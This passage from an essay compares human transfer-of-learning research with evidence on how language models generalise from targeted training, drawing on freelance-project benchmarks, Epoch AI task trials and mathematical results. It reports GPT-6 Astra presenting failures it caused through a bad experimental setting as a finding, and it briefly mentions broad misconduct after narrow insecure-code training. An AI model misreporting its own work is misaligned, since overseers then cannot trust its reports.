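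|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The benefit shrank steadily as the test problems became less like the training problems, and it ended as a small loss on the least similar set. Each set had only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems and could be chance. The steady decline in both models is more convincing. It also fits the human evidence on near and far transfer, although even the "far" problems here were exam questions.

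The second experiment split MATH by difficulty. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did less well on hard ones. Their average scores were still almost the same, between 78.6% and 80.1%, because strong results on the easier levels hid the differences.

In the third, the researchers rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer held. One problem, for example, put subtraction and addition before multiplication and division. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on altered ones, where it often applied the usual rule anyway. Both scores come from a model that had already been trained with RL, so they don't show that RL caused the weakness. The model may have learned the usual rule so thoroughly in pretraining that a single sentence couldn't override it.

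### Paid freelance projects

Exam questions of any kind cover only a small part of the work people do. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, matched 29 public benchmarks to an official list of American occupations. Only 208 of 923 occupations include a task that at least five benchmark questions cover.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on longer work. It has 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing. An agent receives the client's original instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, using the freelancer's work as the standard.

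The best agent at the time, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) to that standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were not of professional quality, and 35.7% were incomplete or unusable, such as a truncated video or an empty folder. The lead researcher, Mantas Mazeika, told Tech Brew (2025) that things "could look very different in five years".

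*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3% of the 240 projects, or about 99. Its table gives about 21% for two slightly earlier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the rise, because all but a few example projects in the index are private. Developers can still prepare for a private test by commissioning freelancers to produce thousands of similar projects and training a model on them. Developers clearly pay attention to the index, since Anthropic included it among the results it published at launch. But they don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles the index's projects.

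Some of the improvement may also come from simple habits, such as delivering the requested file, which Surge AI's model learned from office tasks. That habit would have prevented many of the empty folders submitted in 2025. It would not have fixed the submissions that were complete but poor, so the newer models must also have become better at the work.

Even this index leaves out much of what a job involves. Each project comes with written instructions and ends with one delivery. An employee also has to decide what is worth doing, remember what colleagues agreed last month and notice when a request makes no sense.

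### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research, running small experiments and designing graphics. The first round had 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch AI applies to its own employees, and a score of 100% would mean the organization could safely hand the task over to the model.

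In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with an average of 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, since a manager would have sent back every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that the models it was testing returned no answer in 22% of runs. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, even though it had plenty of examples to copy.

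A second round in November included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

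The 17-point difference between the two leading models is surprising because they are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. If one general ability determined both benchmark scores and performance in real work, they should have been roughly level here too. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were so few tasks, but it is still a reason not to choose an assistant by its benchmark average.

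The headline result partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops every task a model can do, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The average scores are more informative. If the two rounds are comparable, the average for Anthropic's leading model rose by 17 points within weeks.

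Models can also be useful long before they can do a job alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot, and the task suits today's models well because success is a single number that a computer can measure. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the gap arose because better researchers chose the better model.

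In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) similarly found that, in everyday use, Fable 5.2 was close to expert level at much of the intellectual work one can do on a computer, but well behind people in parts of many tasks. Its weak points are now harder to describe because they are no longer simple mistakes.

### Open problems in mathematics

The clearest successes outside test sets are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

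The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also has a 1,147-page AI-made proof on the Yang–Mills problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Physicists appointed by the company have affirmed the proof's computer-checked version. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes their review.

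A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, so these results rule out contamination more completely than any private test could. They are also strong evidence against the idea that models excel only at questions like those in their tests. In mathematics, at least, high scores have come with real achievements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers, and that the same model had already helped to solve long-open problems.

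Whether this is far transfer depends on how different research is from contests. A contest problem has a short solution that its author already knows. Contestants can finish within hours, and on AIME they only need to give a whole number. A researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true or which branch of mathematics might help, and has to produce a proof, which may need new definitions and hundreds of intermediate steps. On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, the subject stays the same, but the length of the task, the demands on memory and the form of the answer change. Research is much further from AIME than one set of contest problems is from another, but much closer to it than law or medicine is. Research and contests also both involve calculating, looking for counterexamples and checking each step.

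Targeted training is possible even for open problems in mathematics. They have no answer key, but programs such as Lean can check a complete formal proof line by line. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with formal proofs. A developer could use such a program in RL to reward a model for any valid proof, including proofs of statements nobody had proved before. OpenAI hasn't published what it trained the model on. If the training included a great deal of proof writing, success at research would be closer to near transfer from proofs than to far transfer from contests.

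### Better generalization or more training

The gap between test scores and usefulness that puzzled Sutskever in 2025 has narrowed a good deal but hasn't closed. Recent models have finished two fifths of a set of private freelance projects and proved open conjectures, which they could not have done if they had only learned to pass tests. But the same generation of models still can't do Epoch AI's routine research to the standard of its staff.

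None of this shows how much of the progress came from transfer. In the same period, pretraining improved and developers spent heavily on new training environments. A model that has practised data analysis and game development will complete more freelance projects in those fields, even if nothing it learned in one helps with the other. We would expect the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% under the piecemeal view after a year of such spending, but also under Amodei's view if training had become broad enough to generalize.

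The pattern of successes fits either view. Models are strongest in mathematics and programming, where developers have trained them the longest. They are weaker at choosing a research question or judging whether a chart is clear, tasks that are hard to check and therefore hard to train on. This is some evidence that models still need training on each kind of task to become broadly capable. However, these tasks might be harder for models for other reasons, and people also find them hard to teach.

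A developer could separate the explanations by adapting the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. It would give a 2025 base model the work-related training that its 2026 models received, then test the old and new models on the private freelance projects. If the old model nearly caught up, most of the year's progress would have come from that training. The developer could then repeat the training without one field, such as game development. Any improvement that remained in that field would be transfer from the other kinds of work.

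## How far the human record applies to language models

Until developers run such experiments on their strongest models, the human record is one of the few guides to what they would find. Its reliability depends on how similarly people and models learn.

### Where the comparison holds

In both people and models, the benefit of practice usually shrinks as tasks become less like the practised one. Thorndike and Woodworth thought the similarity of two tasks depends on the components they share, not on how alike they look. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues tested a version of this idea on five small language models in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026). They sorted problems by topic (probability or combinatorics, the mathematics of counting) and by method. One method is to find a quantity that stays the same throughout a process, and the other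 is to count the same collection in two ways.

To test a model on probability problems solved with the first method, they fine-tuned one copy on combinatorics problems solved with the same method and another on probability problems solved with the other method. They repeated this with each of the four combinations of topic and method as the test. Each training set therefore served once as the match in method and once as the match in topic, so one set being better than the others could not explain the overall result.

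Matching the method helped more than matching the topic in all 20 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment with different topics and methods, it again helped more in all 20, by 14.3 points. Yet the same-topic problems were closer in wording to the test problems. For the Qwen model in the first experiment, practice problems on the right topic that required the wrong method lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, while those on the wrong topic that required the right method raised them by 9.9.

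The theory of identical elements predicts this result, and the researchers named the shared component in advance, which supporters of the theory have rarely done. But all the problems were mathematical, so the result concerns near transfer. A language model wrote the worked solutions, and solutions that use the same method may share phrasing that comparing the problems would not reveal.

Weak controls exaggerate transfer in both people and models because they count other effects as transfer, such as people's expectations and models' earlier knowledge or familiarity with the answer format. *Checking the Checkers* warns that any reward can appear to work on benchmarks older than the model.

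Fair controls may be harder to design for models than for people. Searching for a letter F doesn't harm a volunteer, but a control activity can damage a model, which makes the real training look better than it is. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) describes a control model that trained on the same records of software tasks as another model, except that each request was paired with the actions for a different task. The control learned to ignore requests. It passed none of 1,200 attempts at the final examination, and on another set of tasks it passed 9 times, compared with 133 for the untrained model.

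### Practice, capacity and copies

Language models get far more practice than people do in training experiments. The dual n-back group in the experiment by Redick and colleagues practised for 10 to 13 hours. Each model that Cheng and colleagues trained by RL made about 1.6 million attempts at problems. At ten minutes per attempt, a person would need more than 130 years of full-time work to make that many.

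A model learns much less from each attempt than a person would, because reinforcement learning usually gives it only one reward for a long solution. Still, the human trials may have failed to produce far transfer partly because they were short, as the broader effects of years of schooling suggest. But more practice isn't enough by itself, since many attempts at mathematics problems hardly changed the models' scores in medicine.

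Brain training may also have had an impossible goal in the human trials. It was supposed to increase working memory or fluid intelligence, and Gobet and Sala cite considerable research suggesting that training can't improve either. If these capacities are fixed in adults, the trials are weak evidence about a learner without that limit. Training can change any of a language model's parameters, including those that affect its answers in every subject.

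However, RL seems to work mostly by changing which methods a model uses and how reliably it uses them, so its closest human counterpart may be the 25-minute lesson on the law of large numbers, which helped people with a wide range of problems. But the experimenters explained that rule in words, whereas a model in RL has to find useful methods by trial and error. What the model learns may therefore be more closely tied to the training problems.

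Researchers can also copy a model and train each copy differently. Thorndike had to account for more able pupils choosing Latin, but two copies of a model are identical until training begins. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen on mathematics and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. On CodeContests, a programming test, one copy solved more problems than the base model when each had 1,024 attempts, and the other solved fewer. No initial difference between the copies can explain this, though chance in training or testing might.

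Even a precise result from one base model is weak evidence about other models, just as William James's experiment on his own memory was weak evidence about other people's. The experiment by Redick and colleagues averaged results over 73 people, but many transfer experiments on language models use only one or two base models, and different base models can respond to the same training in opposite ways.

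### Forgetting

Human training studies rarely report that practice damaged unrelated skills, but language models often get worse at some tasks as they improve at others. Gobet and Sala's argument that a zero average rules out hidden benefits therefore doesn't apply to models, because it depends on training doing no harm. An average change of zero across many subject areas can hide large gains in some and large losses in others, so researchers need to report results for each area separately.

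People do forget in some of the same ways, however. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught 305 people and 305 small neural networks where to place plants on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The winter position was always a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120° clockwise. The learners then studied new plants with the same rule, a rule that differed by 30°, or one that differed by 180°. Finally, they took a test on the original plants.

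Both people and networks learned the second task more easily when its rule was similar to the first, but they were then more likely to apply the new rule to the old plants. The networks lost the old rule completely when the new one differed by 30° and kept it when the difference was 180°. The pattern was weaker in people and varied from person to person. Some used one rule for everything, which helped them learn the second task but interfered with the first. Others kept the tasks separate but learned more slowly.

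The experiment suggests that transfer can cause forgetting in any learner that reuses what it knows. It is less helpful for explaining why language models lose points in distant subjects, because the least similar rules interfered least in the experiment. Some of those losses probably occur because training changes how the model answers questions, which can affect even subjects with little in common.

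The human trials did not measure whether memory training made people less honest, so they cannot be used to predict changes in conduct. They have no result to compare with the broad misconduct that language models showed after narrow training on insecure code.

### Pretraining as a counterexample

Pretraining is the strongest reason to doubt that training on one measured target must produce a narrow skill. Pretraining minimizes a single number, the model's average error in predicting the next token, yet it has produced models that can translate, summarize and answer questions.

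When OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in 2019, most language systems learned one task from a dataset of examples made for it. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues called such systems "narrow experts" and suspected that training on single tasks was a major reason they generalized poorly. They instead trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict text from about eight million web documents. GPT-2 showed some ability in reading comprehension, translation and summarizing without training designed for any of them, though OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described these abilities as rudimentary. On CoQA, a test of questions in a conversation, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

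A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. It could attempt a new task from a written instruction or a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. On some tasks it performed nearly as well as systems trained specifically for them, but it struggled with others.

Predicting text can teach a model so much because people write about most of what they do. One document in GPT-2's training data quotes a Canadian politician in French and then gives the English after the words "which translates as". To predict those English words well, a model has to translate. Radford and colleagues point out that when a text contains a question and its answer, predicting the answer is part of predicting the text. A model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would therefore answer the question as well as possible.

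The average error also gives little reward for a narrow trick. If the training text falls into several kinds, then

average error = sum of (share of each kind of text × error on that kind)

Suppose legal documents make up 1% of the text and a model's prediction error is equally large on every kind of text. Halving the error on legal documents alone lowers the average error by only 0.5%. To lower it much further, the model has to improve at predicting many kinds of text. By contrast, a model can get full marks on AIME 2024 by memorizing only thirty numbers.

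In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that prediction error was closely related to performance on other tests. Models with the same error on unseen text performed about equally well on tests such as reading comprehension and common sense, whether they had trained on new text, repeated text or paraphrases. These tests measured how well the models predicted the correct answers, which is very close to what pretraining teaches. The largest model had only 600 million parameters, too few to do well in mathematics or programming.

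Prediction does not have this effect with every kind of data. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in missing symbols in the written formulas of molecules, then tested them on 36 tasks predicting molecules' properties. As training continued, the models kept improving at filling in symbols, but their performance on the tasks after fine-tuning soon levelled off. When the researchers froze a model and trained only a simple predictor on its internal representations, longer pretraining tended to worsen the results on 26 of the 36 tasks.

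One likely reason is that a formula doesn't include what a molecule does in the body, whereas a web page about a drug often does. The chemical models also used a different type of network and training task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied data. But larger chemical models usually performed better, so they learned something useful from the prediction task.

Pretraining therefore shows that training on a single target can produce broad skills. This is consistent with the theory of identical elements, because the training text contains translations, legal arguments and computer programs. A model that learns to translate from thousands of translated sentences has shown near transfer, even though nobody chose those sentences to teach translation. Across all the training text, near transfer of this kind could produce very broad competence.

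### Is there a human counterpart to pretraining?

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said he didn't think pretraining had a human counterpart. Patel suggested childhood, when people spend 13 to 18 years learning about the world before they do much paid work, or evolution, a three-billion-year search that produced the human brain. Sutskever saw similarities with both but thought the differences were large.

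By 15, a person has taken in only a tiny fraction of the data used to pretrain a model and knows much less, but in Sutskever's view understands what they do know more deeply. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people put what they know to use sooner. It compares four models with people from an earlier study on a task that involves finding several solutions by trial and error. People who had already learned the task's causal structure in another setting needed about 5 attempts to find the first solution, compared with 9 for people who had not. Prior learning did not significantly speed up any model's first solution, and any benefit appeared only from the second solution on.

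Evolution may have given people abilities that are hard to learn from text. Sutskever recalled a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Emotions may give people a built-in sense of whether things are going well, which helps them learn without waiting for a final result. Evolution probably also helps with seeing and moving. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people specifically for them, so Sutskever concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

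Patel also suggested that pretraining may be like the first student's 10,000 hours of programming practice, except that developers don't have to supply the practice because it is already in the text. This fits the evidence on why predicting text works. It also explains Sutskever's observation that more pretraining makes a model better at almost everything, without assuming far transfer.

Besides supplying finished skills, pretraining can change how much a model gains from later practice, even before its test scores show any difference. Mao and colleagues compared an OLMo model at two stages of its training. It solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems at both. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one stage reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Childhood and evolution similarly shape how well a person learns later.

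The relevant human evidence depends on what we compare pretraining to. If pretraining is like childhood, then later RL is like training an adult, and the brain-training trials are a reasonable comparison. If pretraining is more like evolution, RL may also have to provide some of what people learn in childhood, and trials with adults are a poor guide. No single comparison fits well enough to determine which evidence applies.

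### How much weight to give it

The human record is most useful as a starting expectation that experiments on models can overturn. Suppose a researcher relies on it to give a 10% chance that some exam-like training will help with distant tasks, and then finds that distant scores have risen. Bayes' rule says how far to revise the estimate:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the rise if the training transfers ÷ chance of the rise if it doesn't)

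If the study has no active control, a change in answer format could easily cause the rise, so the ratio might be only 2. The odds then go from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. If the rise appears in several base models and exceeds the gain from random rewards, the ratio might be 30, which raises the probability to 77%. These figures are illustrative, but by the same reasoning the human record should matter a good deal when the evidence on models is weak and much less when it is strong.

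The right starting expectation also depends on the grade of targeted training.

| Training material | Closest human evidence | Weight of the human record |
|---|---|---|
| The test's own questions | Preparing pupils for one known test | Heavy |
| The benchmark's training split | Practising one memory task | Heavy |
| Look-alike tasks | Practising several similar tasks | Fairly heavy |
| One kind of work environment | Graduate training in one subject | Moderate |
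| Many kinds of work environment | Years of varied schooling | Light |

With the first three, the training covers a narrow range of material in much the same form as the test, so the human evidence gives good reason to expect little far transfer. The main exception is a model that has just finished pretraining, which may improve in many subjects because it is learning to reason at length and finish its answers. Adults in memory trials could already follow instructions and complete a test, so they could not improve in the same way.

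Work environments are more like the human training that transferred to other tasks, because they can teach methods that many jobs need, such as checking a file before sending it. But two years of graduate chemistry did not improve students' statistical reasoning, so a developer who expects broad gains from one kind of environment should be able to name the method that will transfer.

The human trials are a poor basis for a confident prediction about training on a mixture of hundreds of thousands of varied tasks, because nobody has trained a person that way. Pretraining is a closer precedent. It gives good reason to expect broad competence at tasks that resemble some in the mixture, but much less reason to expect it at other tasks.
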